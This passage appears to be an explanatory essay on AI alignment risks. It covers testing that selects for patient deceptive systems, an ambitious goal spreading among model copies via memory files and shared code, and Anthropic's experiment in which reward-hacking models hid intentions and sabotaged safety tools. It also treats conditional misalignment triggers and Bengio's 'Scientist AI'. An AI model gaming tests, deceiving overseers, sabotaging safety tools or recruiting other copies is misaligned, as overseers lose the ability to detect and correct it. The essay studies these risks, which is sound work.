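How much this matters depends on what else training produces. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 80 are well-behaved, 18 are short-sighted reward-seekers and 2 are patient, and that each round of testing removes nine-tenths of the reward-seekers but none of the others. Patient systems make up about 2.4 per cent of the survivors after one round, and a second round barely changes that figure. If training instead never produces a well-behaved system, so that 98 candidates are reward-seekers and 2 are patient, patient systems make up 17 per cent of the survivors after one round and 67 per cent after two. The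 same test is useful in the first case but dangerous in the second, and a developer who sees only that detected cheating is falling can't tell which case applies.

Training against misbehaviour could also change a system instead of replacing it. If Magma caught Alex trying to seize control, it would probably penalise the attempt, which Cotra expects would make Alex "more patient and calculating". A few penalties might equally teach Alex a narrow rule, such as leaving the company's reward records alone. It would again be hard to tell from Alex's later good behaviour which lesson it had learned.

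Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping some tests out of training, so that the results remain informative. Redwood Research doubts that this alone is enough, because other changes to training can make a system better at gaming tests in general.

### One ambitious copy

A long-range goal could become common among copies of a system even if training did not give it to every copy. Redwood Research describes how such a goal might arise in one copy after deployment and spread to others. It could appear by chance or because someone assigned an especially ambitious task. It could also develop in a copy that hid a mistake and then had to hide the cover-up, with more to lose each time. Or a system that had always sought reward might end up in a situation with no reward to seek, and reflect on what to pursue instead.

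A copy with a long-term goal would have a reason to recruit other copies, since they could help advance the goal. It might write to their memory files, post in shared channels or change code they all use. Copies that care only about their current reward have no comparable reason to spread that motivation. As an example of a chance trait spreading through what a model reads, Redwood Research mentions a period when Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler".

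Even a rare goal is likely to appear when a company runs enough copies of a model. If one copy in a million forms an ambitious goal, about ten in ten million will have one. How far it spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy, including converts, wins over. If the average is 0.5, the total reaches only about 20. If the average is 1.5, the twentieth round of conversions alone adds about 33,000.

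No one has measured that number for ambitious goals. Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face took up a plan that others had posted, but they already had much the same task, so the plan served their existing aims. Persuading a copy to adopt a new goal may be much harder. Redwood Research considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for AI systems inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it describes all the current options as implausible. Its remedies include restricting hidden communication between copies, checking motives throughout deployment, and testing whether a few deliberately bad copies can corrupt the rest.

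The connection to misspecified rewards is even weaker on this route. A flawed reward might make copies easier to convert, because a narrow interest in reward gives them little reason to resist, but the long-range goal itself could come from a chance event or an instruction.

### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic's team first showed a pretrained model some ways to game its rewards. The team then trained the model on coding environments that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although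 nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

The instructions given during training had a large effect on misalignment. Strictly forbidding reward hacking made sabotage and lying more likely in models that learned to hack anyway. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the opposite approach, inoculation prompting, which presents hacking during training as compatible with good behaviour. Misalignment rose clearly at about the point where models started to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Models that hacked under inoculation prompts had about the same misalignment scores as those that never hacked.

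So a model can learn the same cheating with or without the wider misbehaviour. This is probably because a model that cheats against instructions also learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission doesn't. In a separate experiment, training language models on insecure code led them to adopt unrelated harmful behaviours. Ngo and colleagues similarly suggest that this training may have reversed a general representation of what is desirable.

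Permission to hack seems to prevent wider misalignment only in some forms. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as consistent with being aligned. The model came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. Unlike the prompts, however, this training did not prevent the wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model that scores low on standard tests for misalignment might therefore still be misaligned.

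Whether any of these models had long-range goals is a separate question. A system with plans for the future would benefit from sabotaging a safety tool that might later expose it. But a model that had learned to act like an untrustworthy AI would also be expected to sabotage the tool, even without a particular goal. The hidden goal in the IBTimes UK headline, maximising reward, could also mean only wanting to pass the current test.

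To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the model a choice between a benefit now and a larger one long after its episode ends. A model with a lasting goal should forgo the immediate benefit, and should pursue the same goal across unrelated tasks. A model that had only learned to misbehave would more likely do whatever harm its current task allowed. Without such results, the experiments are good evidence that flawed rewards can cause bad behaviour far beyond the original cheating, but weak evidence that they produce long-range planners.

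### Longer tasks and longer goals

AI systems can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, although cheating has made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't by itself mean that a system has longer-range goals.

Training on longer tasks can nevertheless produce longer-range goals. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, it benefits from caring about everything that affects the result until then. Suppose the system takes two hours to do a job that takes a person 40. Training on such jobs rewards concern for the next two hours but does not require concern for the day after. If developers move on to projects that take the system six months, training will reward concern for the next six months, which might be long enough to gain power and use it.

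Generalisation could extend the horizon further than this. Ngo and colleagues note that language-model-style networks trained on short algorithmic problems can often solve longer ones. This is much better evidence that networks can generalise to longer tasks than that they will develop longer-range goals, since a network can learn to add numbers with more digits than it saw in training without having any goals about the future.

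Developers can weaken the connection by dividing the work. Redwood Research suggests replacing one assignment, such as "advance the frontier of AI capabilities", with many small ones, each with part of the budget and a separate agent. An agent with a small assignment has less opportunity to gain power and less time to benefit from it. But the agents would also coordinate less well, like departments in a large bureaucracy, so the developer would lose some of the usefulness that made long tasks attractive.

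### Capable systems without goals

If long tasks produce planners, one response is to build capable systems that don't perform tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about those theories. The system could help researchers find treatments, help design safer AI, or act as a guardrail by blocking an agent's proposed action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high.

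A system's predictions can still influence events, as the forecast of a bank failure did. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Asked about the bank, it would estimate the chance of failure if nobody read the estimate. This removes the reward for causing a panic, but the estimate could be wrong if people do read it.

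Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make this system safer. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring it closer to them. With a flawed objective, by contrast, more computation makes Goodhart's law worse, because the agent gets better at exploiting the flaws. This difference is real, but the guardrail would not escape misspecification entirely, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. An accurate estimate of the wrong kind of harm could let a dangerous action through.

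The proposal conflicts with Barnett and Gillen's claim that new science requires a system that pursues outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions are enough to generate hypotheses and choose good experiments, without an agent. Both sides could be partly right. If people chose and ran the experiments, a system without goals might contribute a great deal to science but work more slowly than an agent, because it would depend on human direction. Barnett and Gillen think a system learns much less efficiently when people direct its learning.

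Commercial pressure works against accepting that loss. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents that can do almost anything a person can, and much of what people do requires acting as well as understanding. They also warn that a developer who feels pressed by competitors will take less care. For companies that build agents anyway, they suggest compromises such as restricting the agents to one field, a few kinds of action or short planning horizons, or having a Scientist AI check what the agents do.

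A company that sold only predictions would also have little control over how customers used them. A customer could write a short program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the action most likely to double a firm's profits within ten years and carried out each answer. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would be a planner with a ten-year horizon and an objective set by the customer.
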